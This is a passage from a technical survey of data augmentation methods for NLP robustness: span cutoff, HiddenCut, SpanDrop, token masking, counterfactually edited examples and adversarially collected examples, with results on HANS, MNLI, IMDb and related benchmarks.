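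*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested a related idea by scaling the output of the attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that link words across long distances in a sentence. Multiplying their output by 1.5 raised the model's HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, while multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%. The direction of these changes fits the missed connection hypothesis, but they are much smaller than BERT's gain from 405 inverted sentences.

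## What does a model learn when part of its input is hidden?

Adding inverted sentences to MNLI helps because researchers had already found that BERT relies on word overlap. Hiding part of each input doesn't require knowing in advance what the model relies on. If a model classifies a review as positive because of a single word, training it on a copy without that word can teach it to use other evidence for the same label. Such a copy, a partial view of the example, keeps the original label and takes almost no computation to make because the hidden part is chosen at random.

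A model that has learned to use several clues should cope better when one of them is missing or misleading in new data. Whether hiding part of the input teaches a model to do this depends on which words remain. If they still contain the shortcut, the model can keep relying on it. If the hidden words determined the answer, the original label is wrong for the remaining text.

### Hiding tokens, features and spans

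*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced a family of methods called cutoff. A text enters the model as a table of numbers with one row per token and one column per embedding dimension. Token cutoff sets a few random rows to zero, so the model loses those tokens entirely, including their position encodings. Feature cutoff sets a few columns to zero, so every token loses the same part of its embedding. Span cutoff hides a run of neighbouring tokens.

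Most fine-tuning already uses dropout, which sets individual numbers to zero at random. But a word whose embedding has lost a tenth of its numbers is still easy to recognise. Cutoff removes whole rows or columns of the embedding matrix to prevent this.

For span cutoff, a fixed share r of the text determines the length of the span, and the starting point s is random:

ℓ = ⌊r · L⌋ and s drawn from {0, 1, …, L − ℓ}

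With r = 0.1, a 25-token sentence loses a span of two tokens, which can start at any of 24 positions. A sentence of fewer than ten tokens loses nothing, because the span length ℓ rounds down to zero. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a reviewer writes that some actors have "so much charisma" that you would happily listen to them reading the phone book. If either the mention of charisma or the remark about listening is hidden, the other still makes the review positive.

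The training loss for an example x with label y and N partial views x₁, …, x_N has three parts:

CE(x, y) + a · Σᵢ CE(xᵢ, y) + b · JS(p₀, p₁, …, p_N)

CE is the cross-entropy, p₀ is the model's prediction for the full text and pᵢ its prediction for view i. The last part is a consistency loss called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages all N + 1 predictions and measures how far each one lies from that average:

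JS = 1/(N+1) · Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p_avg)

Suppose the model gives a positive review a 90% chance of being positive when it sees the full text and 70% when it sees a partial view. The average of the two predictions is 80%, and the divergence is about 0.03. The cross-entropy on the partial view is 0.36, so if the two losses have equal weights, the label has much more influence than the consistency loss.

The MNLI ablation fits this. RoBERTa-base scored 87.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 88.21% with span cutoff and no consistency loss. Adding the consistency loss at its best weight, b = 1, raised accuracy to 88.36%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from training on the partial views with their labels. At b = 3, accuracy fell to 88.12%, slightly lower than without the consistency loss, although Shen and colleagues write that the loss helps consistently. The consistency loss mattered more in German-to-English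 translation, where it raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 36.7 to 37.6.

### Does agreement between views guarantee accuracy?

Shen and colleagues justify the consistency loss with a result from co-training, a method that trains two classifiers on different views of the same data. If p₁ and p₂ are the predicted labels for two views, they state that

P(p₁ ≠ p₂) ≥ max{ P(p₁ is wrong), P(p₂ is wrong) }

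The inequality can't hold in general, because making predictions agree doesn't always make them accurate, as this account requires. If a model predicts "entailment" for every example, its predictions always agree, but half of them are wrong on HANS.

The original theorem's conditions exclude this case. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester consider two rules that each use only one view of the input. In a standard example, one rule classifies a web page from its own text and the other from the text of links that point to it. They assume that the views are conditionally independent given the label, so once you know the page's topic, its text gives you no further information about the link text. The label is then the only thing that could make the rules agree, so frequent agreement means that both have learned the label.

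Leaving out the corrections for limited data and for rules that sometimes abstain, their bound for each class i is

P(h₁ ≠ i | y = i) ≤ P(h₁ ≠ i | h₂ = i) / γᵢ, with γᵢ = P(h₁ = i | h₂ = i) − P(h₁ ≠ i | h₂ = i)

If h₁ agrees with h₂ 95% of the time whenever h₂ answers i, then γᵢ is 0.90 and the error is at most 5.6%. The bound requires γᵢ to be positive for every class, which rules out a model that always gives one answer. Even then, the class names may be swapped, so it takes a few labeled examples to tell which class is which.

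Cutoff badly violates the independence assumption. With token cutoff at 15%, a given word has a 72% chance of appearing in both of two partial views, and the consistency loss also includes the full text, which contains both views. The predictions can therefore agree because the views share a shortcut. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their views overlap but don't discuss how this affects the bound. Dasgupta and colleagues describe independence as "at best only approximately true in practice" even for co-training.

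*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) reviews later proofs that allow some dependence between the views, and proves that two classifiers can improve each other if they start out disagreeing enough. The benefit still comes from differences in what the two classifiers have learned. Those differences are small when the same network processes two heavily overlapping views.

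All these results also concern unlabeled data, where agreement between views replaces the missing labels. Cutoff has a label for every partial view, and the cross-entropy on those labels already penalises a model that always gives the same answer. Cutoff's consistency loss is better understood as a regulariser, like SMART's penalty on perturbed embeddings, and experiments have to show whether it helps.

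### Cutoff against adversarial training

Shen and colleagues compared cutoff with the embedding perturbations of FreeLB and SMART on the development sets of eight GLUE tasks. The table gives RoBERTa-large's average and its results on the three tasks where the methods differ most.

| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large | GLUE average | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 89.8 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 71.1 |
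| SMART | 90.0 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.6 |
| Token cutoff | 90.0 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 70.0 |
| Feature cutoff | 90.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 71.1 |
| Span cutoff | 90.3 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 71.5 |

Span cutoff has the highest average, but it beats SMART only on MRPC (paraphrases) and CoLA (grammatical acceptability), ties with it on four tasks and does worse on two. Most of its lead over FreeLB comes from RTE, where the 2.9-point gap is eight answers on a development set of 277 pairs. Shen and colleagues also chose the weights a and b on the validation data, which slightly inflates the result. On this evidence, cutoff matches adversarial training in ordinary accuracy.

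Cutoff's main advantage is supposed to be speed. With T gradient steps, FreeLB and SMART need 1 + T forward and 1 + T backward passes per update. Shen and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for cutoff. Their backward count is too low, because the loss includes the partial view and its gradient has to pass back through that copy too. Per example, cutoff with one partial view takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. That is half as much as an adversarial method with T = 3, but as much as one with T = 1. Cutoff is still easier to implement, since it needs no search.

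These are in-distribution scores, so none of them measures robustness to a shift.

### HiddenCut and the out-of-distribution tests

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *HiddenCut*, ran such tests with a method that removes spans of the vectors inside the network, after each layer, instead of words at the input. They argue that hiding words at the input can remove the only evidence for the label. Each layer passes information between words before any vectors are removed, so the vectors around a word such as "superb" retain some trace of it even after its own vector is set to zero.

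HiddenCut also aims at the words that the model uses most. In each layer, every attention head distributes weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token. HiddenCut adds up the attention that token i receives and averages over the P heads:

aᵢ = (1/P) · Σⱼ Σₖ A[j][k][i]

Here A[j][k][i] is the weight that head j gives to token i when it updates token k. HiddenCut picks a random starting point among the 40% of tokens with the highest scores and removes a span covering 10% of the text. It repeats this in every layer, so the spans differ between layers and change as the model trains. The loss has the same three parts as the loss for cutoff.

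Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the Quora question pairs and MNLI, then tested each model on data built to expose shortcuts. The IMDb counterfactual set and the contrast set both consist of reviews that people edited to reverse the sentiment.

| Test set (training set) | Examples | RoBERTa-base | Span cutoff | HiddenCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set (SST-2) | 588 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
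| IMDb counterfactual set (SST-2) | 733 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| PAWS (Quora) | 669 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| HANS (MNLI) | 30,000 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, first round (MNLI) | 1,000 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.8 |

Span cutoff makes almost no difference, with gains of less than one point on four tests and a tiny loss on the fifth. HiddenCut raises all five scores by 1.6 to 3.4 points, which is 15 to 21 more correct answers on each of the four smaller tests.

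Chen and colleagues report one score per method on each test, without the number of seeds or a standard deviation. This matters most for HANS, because accuracy on its non-entailed overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points across McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs. Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so they alone would give the overall score a standard deviation of about two points, and the gap between two single runs a standard deviation of nearly three. RoBERTa may vary less than BERT, but HiddenCut's lead of 3.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning is not clearly larger than chance would produce. HiddenCut scored higher on all five tests, which is some evidence that it helps, though the five scores come from only three fine-tuned models per method.

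Two of the scores are also too low for the improvement to mean much. On Adversarial NLI, all three methods are at chance. On PAWS, HiddenCut scores 41.5%, while a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score close to 70%. RoBERTa trained with HiddenCut therefore still treats most pairs with the same words as paraphrases.

Partial views will probably help little here, because hiding a word in the premise turns a pair with complete word overlap into one with incomplete overlap, under the same label. The inverted sentences supplied pairs that had complete overlap but were not entailments, and hiding words creates no such pairs. Entailment therefore stays as common as before among fully overlapping pairs.

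The results on edited reviews are easier to explain. In Chen and colleagues' attention maps, ordinary RoBERTa attends mostly to "8 stars" in "I would rate 8 stars out of 10" and very little to the scale. When an editor changes the 10 to 20, it still predicts a positive review, while the HiddenCut model spreads its attention more evenly and predicts a negative one. These examples are hand-picked, but they show the kind of error that the method could correct, because the sentence contains a second clue that the model can use when the first is hidden.

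The ablations measured only ordinary accuracy. On SST-2, RoBERTa scored 94.8% without HiddenCut, 95.4% with random spans removed from its hidden layers and 95.8% with spans chosen by attention. On QNLI it scored 92.8%, 93.5% and 93.7%. Removing random spans therefore produced most of the gain. The advantage of attention also depended on tuning. When spans had to start at one of the top 10% of tokens by attention, rather than the top 40%, SST-2 accuracy fell to 95.2%, below random selection. The SST-2 differences are tiny, since 0.4 points is three or four of the 872 sentences in the development set. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on HANS or the edited reviews, so it is unknown whether choosing spans by attention contributes to robustness. They also did not include SMART, FreeLB or ALUM in the out-of-distribution tests.

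### Deleting spans and closing the gap

Cutoff leaves a gap in the input, because the remaining words keep their original positions. *SPANDROP* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2022) instead deletes spans from the text and joins up what is left. SpanDrop is meant for long inputs in which only a few parts matter, such as ten paragraphs with a question whose answer depends on two sentences. It resembles random word deletion, but a span can be a word, a phrase or a whole sentence.

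Suppose a text has n spans, of which m are supporting facts, the parts that determine the answer. SpanDrop deletes each span independently with probability p, so all the supporting facts survive with probability

(1 − p)^m

If each fact in a document is hidden independently with probability p, the m facts that support the label all survive with probability (1 − p)^m, regardless of the document's length n. A long document therefore yields a huge number of different copies without any extra risk to the label, as long as m stays small. With p = 0.1 and m = 10, all ten facts survive in 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% of copies.

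SpanDrop has a side effect on length. A text of 300 spans shrinks to about 270, give or take five, and the chance that a copy keeps all 300 is about two in a hundred trillion. The model then trains on texts that are systematically shorter than the ones it will meet in use. Beta-SpanDrop fixes this by drawing a new deletion rate π for every copy before it deletes anything:

π ~ Beta(γ, γ(1 − p)/p)

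The average rate is still p. The parameter γ controls how much the rate varies, and a very large γ gives back ordinary SpanDrop. Qi and colleagues use γ = 1, which for p = 0.1 means a Beta(1, 9) distribution with density 9(1 − π)⁸. The chance that all ten facts survive is the average of (1 − π)¹⁰ over this distribution:

∫₀¹ (1 − π)¹⁰ · 9(1 − π)⁸ dπ = 9/19 = 47.4%

For m facts, the result is 9/(9 + m). By the same formula, a text of 300 spans has a 2.9% chance of remaining intact, so the model regularly sees full-length examples.

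SpanDrop and Beta-SpanDrop both remove one of the ten supporting facts on average, but Beta-SpanDrop concentrates the losses in fewer copies. Copies that lose any facts lose an average of about 1.5 under SpanDrop and 1.9 under Beta-SpanDrop. The difference between the two methods shrinks quickly when there are fewer facts. With two supporting facts, both survive in 81.0% of copies under SpanDrop and 81.8% under Beta-SpanDrop.

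### A synthetic test of position bias

Qi and colleagues first tried the method on an invented task called FindAnimals. A small transformer takes the name of an animal and a string of 300 letters, and predicts whether the string contains the letters of the name in order, with any number of other letters in between. If the name is "cat", the supporting facts are the letters "c", "a" and "t".

This made it possible to create a distribution shift with a known cause. In one training set, the letters of the name were always at positions 10, 110 and 210, while in the test set they could be anywhere. With ordinary training, the model learned the positions. Masking random letters didn't help, because the other letters stay where they were. Both versions of SpanDrop greatly reduced the error. With p = 0.1, deletion moves the third letter an average of about 21 places to the left. This distance varies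 by about four places under SpanDrop and about 19 under Beta-SpanDrop, so the model can't rely on a fixed position.

In another training set, all the letters fell within the first 100 positions. Beta-SpanDrop again improved on ordinary training, and it also outperformed masking and plain SpanDrop. Deletion can only move letters towards the start, so this improvement can't come from practice with later positions.

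Length affected performance as Qi and colleagues had predicted. After training on strings of 300 letters, the SpanDrop model did best on test strings of about 270 letters and quickly got worse on longer ones. The Beta-SpanDrop model performed well until the strings exceeded 300 letters. With 200 training examples, both versions did as well as ordinary training did with five to twenty times as many examples. With plenty of data, Beta-SpanDrop still helped, but SpanDrop made the model worse.

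### What happened on real text

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned ELECTRA-base on four tasks with long inputs: HotpotQA, MultiRC, DocRED and SQuAD. Questions in HotpotQA and MultiRC require information from several sentences, and DocRED involves identifying how two entities in a document are related. HotpotQA's joint F1 combines scores for the answer and the choice of supporting sentences.

| Score of ELECTRA-base | Ordinary | SpanDrop | Beta-SpanDrop |
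|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, joint F1 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| MultiRC, exact match (development set) | 40.1 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| MultiRC, exact match (test set) | 39.1 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| DocRED, relation F1 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 92.8 |

All of these scores are in-distribution, so the only evidence that SpanDrop helps under a shift comes from the letter strings. The gains are below one point except on MultiRC, which has the smallest training set (5,131 questions). This fits the idea that deletion helps most when data are scarce. But Beta-SpanDrop's gain on MultiRC falls from 4.7 points on the development set to 2.0 on the test set, so part of the development-set gain probably comes from choosing the settings on that set.

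The set-up also differs from the theory. According to an appendix, Qi and colleagues never deleted the sentences that annotators had marked as supporting evidence in HotpotQA, MultiRC and DocRED, so the label always stayed valid and the survival probabilities didn't matter. Elsewhere they present SpanDrop as a remedy for the cost of such annotations, and note that it needs only a rough estimate of the number of supporting facts. The experiments don't test SpanDrop without the annotations. The risk would have been moderate, because these datasets average about two supporting sentences per question, and roughly a fifth of the copies would have lost evidence at p = 0.1.

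On SQuAD, which has no such annotations, Qi and colleagues kept every span that shared two consecutive words with the question. This is easy to do, but it could strengthen a shortcut in which the model looks for the answer near text that resembles the question. Such text makes up a larger share of the shortened passages, and the answer tends to be close to it. Qi and colleagues didn't test their models on adversarial SQuAD, whose distracting sentences mislead models that use this shortcut.

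### When the hidden words decide the answer

When the words that indicate the label aren't protected, hiding text is safer if the input repeats the evidence for that label. With token cutoff at 15%, a review whose sentiment depends on one word loses that word in 15% of copies. If three separate words each reveal the sentiment, all three disappear in only 0.3% of copies. Long reviews usually have several such words, but short ones often have only one. For example, removing "superb" from "The film was superb" leaves "The film was" with a positive label.

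That fragment does little harm through the cross-entropy loss, because "The film was dull" produces the same fragment with a negative label, and the two roughly cancel out. The consistency loss does more harm because it pulls the prediction for the full sentence towards the prediction for the fragment. This makes the model less sure of its answer for the full sentence, even though the word "superb" shows that the review is positive.

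Negation is worse, because hiding "not" in "The film was not dull" leaves strong evidence for the wrong answer. With cutoff, the model can at least learn that a gap before "dull" might have held a "not". Deleting the word and closing the gap mislabels the example, because "The film was dull" keeps its positive label. Deletion is therefore riskier than masking for single words, even though it did better on position bias.

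In NLI, a missing word in either sentence can change the relation between them. "Two dogs run through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but "Two run through a field" does not, since the two could be children. Training on partial inputs also rewards the model for guessing the label from the remaining words, which may be only spuriously correlated with it.

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on MNLI peaked when they hid 15% of the tokens, 20% of the features or a span covering 10% of the text. They suggest that hiding more helped less because the original labels were no longer correct. HiddenCut's MNLI accuracy also peaked when the spans covered 10% of the text, at 88.2%, and fell to 87.6% when they covered 40%.

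Fine-tuning seems to tolerate some wrong labels. Chen and colleagues point out that removing a few words can easily make an acceptable sentence in CoLA unacceptable. Yet span cutoff raised RoBERTa-base's CoLA score from 63.6 to 64.7, and HiddenCut raised it to 66.2. HiddenCut's larger gain fits their argument that cuts inside the network are less likely to make the label wrong, though it could have other causes.

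### Masking in larger and newer models

Recent studies have mostly returned to the simplest version, which masks random tokens. Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, fine-tuned three models to identify the language of each word in texts that mix Spanish and English. They then tested the models, without further training, on texts that mix Nepali and English, which is a real distribution shift.

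| F1 on Nepali-English text, by share of tokens masked in training | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 73.9 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 81.9 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 80.2 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 82.6 |

Under the shift, masking 10% of the tokens added about two points for two of the models and nothing for Qwen. On the Spanish-English text the models had trained on, the gains were at most 0.4 points, so masking helped more under the shift. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate more masking, but three models from different families, with one score per setting, are weak evidence for that.

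They also tried part-of-speech tagging, which got steadily worse with more masking. They attribute this to the task's large number of labels (17). Another possibility is that neighbouring words are less useful for predicting a hidden word's label. A hidden word is usually in the same language as the words around it, but it may well be a different part of speech.

In *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a generative model, to follow instructions. They were concerned that masking could remove information needed for the answer, so they gave the model each training example twice in a row, once intact and once with 10% of the tokens masked. They left examples with short answers unmasked. The fine-tuned model then had to answer questions from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Averaged over the positions where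 that document could appear, accuracy was 11.8 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Models often overlook information in the middle of a long input, which is a kind of position bias, as in the letter strings. Here masking did reduce the bias, although it doesn't change the position of anything in the input. Zhuang and colleagues think that the model learns to concentrate its attention on fewer tokens, which is nearly the opposite of how Chen and colleagues explain HiddenCut's success.

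The best choice of what to hide also differs in generative models. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) continued the pre-training of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a small collection of mathematical text, repeated dozens of times. For the smallest model, average accuracy on mathematics was 44.5% without masking and 44.8% with either random masking or masking of only the hardest tokens to predict. Masking the most predictable half of the tokens raised it to 45.3%, and the full method, EntroDrop, reached 45.5%.

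HiddenCut did best when it removed what the model attends to most, whereas EntroDrop does best when it removes what the model could already predict. The tasks may explain the difference. A sentiment classifier gives one answer for a whole review and can often infer it from the rest of the text. A generative model has to predict every next token, and if a number is removed from a calculation, the remaining text may not be enough to predict the next line. For both methods, the choice of what to remove makes only a small difference to the results.

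Outside mathematics, random masking also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average on general benchmarks from 75.6% to 74.4%, while EntroDrop kept it at 75.5%. Random masking changed the two smaller models' averages by less than half a point, raising one and lowering the other.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared masking with random replacement in a 150-million-parameter model trained from scratch on the same 75 million tokens for up to 100 or more passes. They did not test deletion or the hiding of spans. Masking 15% of the tokens lowered the best validation loss from 4.015 to 3.910, and replacing 15% with random tokens lowered it to 3.841. They suggest that a mask marks where information is missing, whereas with random replacement the model has to use context to work out which words are unreliable.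 The mask token also never appears in ordinary text, which was one of Qi and colleagues' reasons for deleting spans instead.

Part of the benefit of hiding input may have little to do with the model seeing only part of it. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that random masking of the input explains most of diffusion models' advantage when they train repeatedly on little data. But dropout inside the network and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, produced similar gains without hiding any words.

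## Do examples written to fool a model or flip a label beat ordinary new ones?

Hiding words at random can't produce an example with a new correct answer, but a person can easily write one. Researchers have paid people to do this in two ways. In counterfactual augmentation, a worker changes an existing example as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. In adversarial data collection, the method behind Adversarial NLI, a worker writes new examples to fool a model. The same money could buy ordinary new examples, so both methods should be compared with an equal amount of ordinary data.

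### How an edited pair breaks a shortcut

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The words "sports movie" now appear in both a negative and a positive review, so a model can't use them to tell the two apart.

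Suppose 100 training reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. If workers edit all 100 to reverse their labels but keep the word, the enlarged set has 200 reviews with "horror", 100 of each label, and the word no longer predicts the label. This works even if nobody suspected the shortcut in advance, whereas McCoy and colleagues already suspected word overlap. Linear classifiers trained on the original reviews associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, and both associations disappeared when Kaushik and colleagues added the edited reviews.

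For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" is an entailment. One worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", a contradiction. About 1,670 SNLI pairs, together with four edited versions of each, formed a training set of 8,300 pairs.

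A model can often predict an SNLI label from the hypothesis alone, and editing only the premise targets this known weakness. A network given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on the 8,300 originals and edits.

The table compares BERT models trained on equal numbers of examples.

| Accuracy of BERT (%) | Ordinary examples | Originals and edits |
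|---|---|---|
| *Trained on 3,400 reviews* | | |
| IMDb, original | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| IMDb, edited | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| *Trained on 8,300 NLI pairs* | | |
| SNLI, original | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| SNLI, edited premise | 44.6 | 64.6 |
| SNLI, edited hypothesis | 66.1 | 69.6 |

The large gains on edited test examples come partly from their resemblance to the edited training data. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time, so the edits have a recognisable style. That style can't explain the gains of four to five points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, which are the best evidence that counterfactual augmentation helps under a natural shift. For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues tested only on SNLI and its edited versions.

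### The size-matched test on NLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used MNLI to test the same NLI edits on text from other sources. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets:

- the 8,300 originals and edits
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, for which they drew five different samples
- the 1,700 original pairs, or seeds, without any edits

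They trained 20 models on each set, varying the random seed, learning rate and batch size, and compared the median scores on MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs.

Models trained on the seeds plus the 6,600 edits did better than models trained on the seeds alone, but no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs (8,300).

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on two collections of diagnostic examples. One has automatically altered MNLI pairs in six categories: antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, length and spelling errors. The other, from GLUE, covers word meaning, sentence structure, logic and general knowledge. In most categories, training on the edits again worked about as well as training on ordinary data.

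Models trained with the edited examples did worse on the negation test, even compared with models trained on the seeds alone. Every hypothesis in that test ends with "and false is not true", which adds a negation word without changing the answer. SNLI's contradictions often contain such words, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the association between negation words and the contradiction label. Their models consistently scored below 3% on HANS, so the paper leaves out the detailed results.

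To explain why the edits had no advantage, they counted the distinct words and word sequences in each training set.

| Distinct sequences | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 originals and edits | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The edits roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences, which may be why they improved on the seeds. But an edited pair repeats most of its original, so each edit added only about three new sequences, while each additional ordinary pair would have added about six if the first 1,700 ordinary pairs were as varied as the seeds. The set with edits still did as well on MNLI as the ordinary set, despite having 30% fewer sequences, so the edits must also have helped in some way other than adding variety.

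### Why edits miss useful features

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) confirmed the suspicion about negation. Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, contradictions were even more common in the edited data than in the seeds. On the same negation test, models scored 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on an equal number that included edits. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Workers looking for the quickest way to change a label tend to reuse a few tricks, and models can learn each trick as a new shortcut.

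A second problem is that pairing an example with its edited version removes the link between the label and every unedited feature, including the features that people would use. This happens even if every edit is sensible. Take a premise in which a lady stands beside her two children while they eat a pizza. A worker turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" from an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions contain "two", so a model learns from this pair that numbers don't matter, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the label.

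Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this effect myopia and work out when it outweighs the benefit. Their model is a linear classifier whose features follow normal distributions. Let e be the total strength of the genuine features that workers edit, u the strength of the genuine features they leave alone, and s the strength of the spurious ones. A classifier trained on the original data uses all three, while one trained with the edits uses only the first. The second is closer to an ideal classifier, which would use every genuine feature and no spurious one, when

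u / e < s / (e + u)

If the spurious features are as strong as all the genuine ones combined, the edits must cover more than half of the genuine strength. Joshi and He analyse nearly the same model and give a stricter threshold of about 77%, but solving their equations also gives one half. Fan and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on relatively few features, so edits cover most of them, while NLI depends on many. That would explain why the same method helped on Yelp but not on MNLI.

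Joshi and He tested the idea by sorting the SNLI edits into types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Accuracy by type of test edit (%) | Replaced words | Insertions | Quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Trained on replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
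| Trained on insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Trained on replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on examples edited by inserting words raised accuracy on insertion edits by four points but lowered it on negation edits by fourteen. Training on examples with replaced phrases worked better overall, probably because almost any part of a sentence can be a phrase. When Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the dataset at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose.

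This also explains why edits help most when data are scarce. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, training with edits gave better MNLI accuracy than training with ordinary SNLI pairs, but with more examples the ordinary pairs gave better accuracy. More ordinary pairs keep adding new features, while more edits mostly repeat the same types of change. Edits also help less when the pre-trained model is better. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. RoBERTa can apparently learn rare but useful features from ordinary data, so it gains less from edits and still misses the features they leave out.

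### What does an edit cost?

An edited example that teaches a model no more than a new one would still be worth buying if it cost less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, which turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000.

Khashabi and colleagues group each original question with its edits. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, a budget b pays for C groups of c questions each, where

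b = (1 + (c − 1) · r) · C

With a budget of 1,500 units and groups of four questions, a group costs 2 units when r is one third, so the budget buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. It buys about 2,140 questions when r is 0.6 and 1,500 when r is 1, the same number as without edits.

At r = 0.6, RoBERTa was about 9% more accurate on questions edited by experts when trained on the groups than when trained on new questions alone, and 4.5% more accurate on questions from MultiRC. Only 260 MultiRC questions have yes/no answers, so 4.5% is about 12 of them. At r = 1 there was no clear gain. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that an edit is worth about as much as a new example, and the advantage comes from getting more examples for the same money.

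It is uncertain whether editing an example is cheaper than writing a new one. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost $0.60. Joshi and He cite a 2020 study of NLI by Bowman, Palomaki and others, which found that edits cost about as much as new examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's workers needed about four minutes to edit an NLI sentence and five to edit a review. If edits save no money, the best reason to collect them is that no more original examples are available, for instance in a language with little text or for a product with few users.

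### Training on questions that fool a model

Adversarial data collection avoids one weakness of edits because workers write whole new sentences, but it's slow. In Adversarial NLI, workers took nearly five minutes on average for each example that fooled the model and passed the check. Unlike the test set, the training set also keeps examples that the model got right.

Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with the same number of adversarial examples. This raised accuracy on other adversarial examples, from 45.1% to 72.6% on the first round of Adversarial NLI, from 26.1% to 42.9% on the second and from 27.1% to 42.0% on the third. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by half a point at most.

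Adding adversarial examples to the ordinary data instead raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a numerical reasoning test from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed its scores on the negation and word overlap tests. About a third of the analysed examples from the first two rounds involved numbers. Here too, the model improved mostly on what the workers had chosen to write about.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment that randomly assigned workers to three groups. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers appear in the text. One group earned a bonus for every question that fooled BERT, another for every question that fooled ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions must come from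 the instructions and incentives.

The researchers took the 11,300 questions that had succeeded in fooling BERT. For comparison, they drew two random sets with the same number of questions per passage, one from everything the adversarial group had written and one from the questions written by the group without a model. They added each set to 23,100 existing questions and fine-tuned RoBERTa ten times. The table shows the average share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

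| Training questions for RoBERTa | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| + questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| + random questions from adversarial writers | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| + ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

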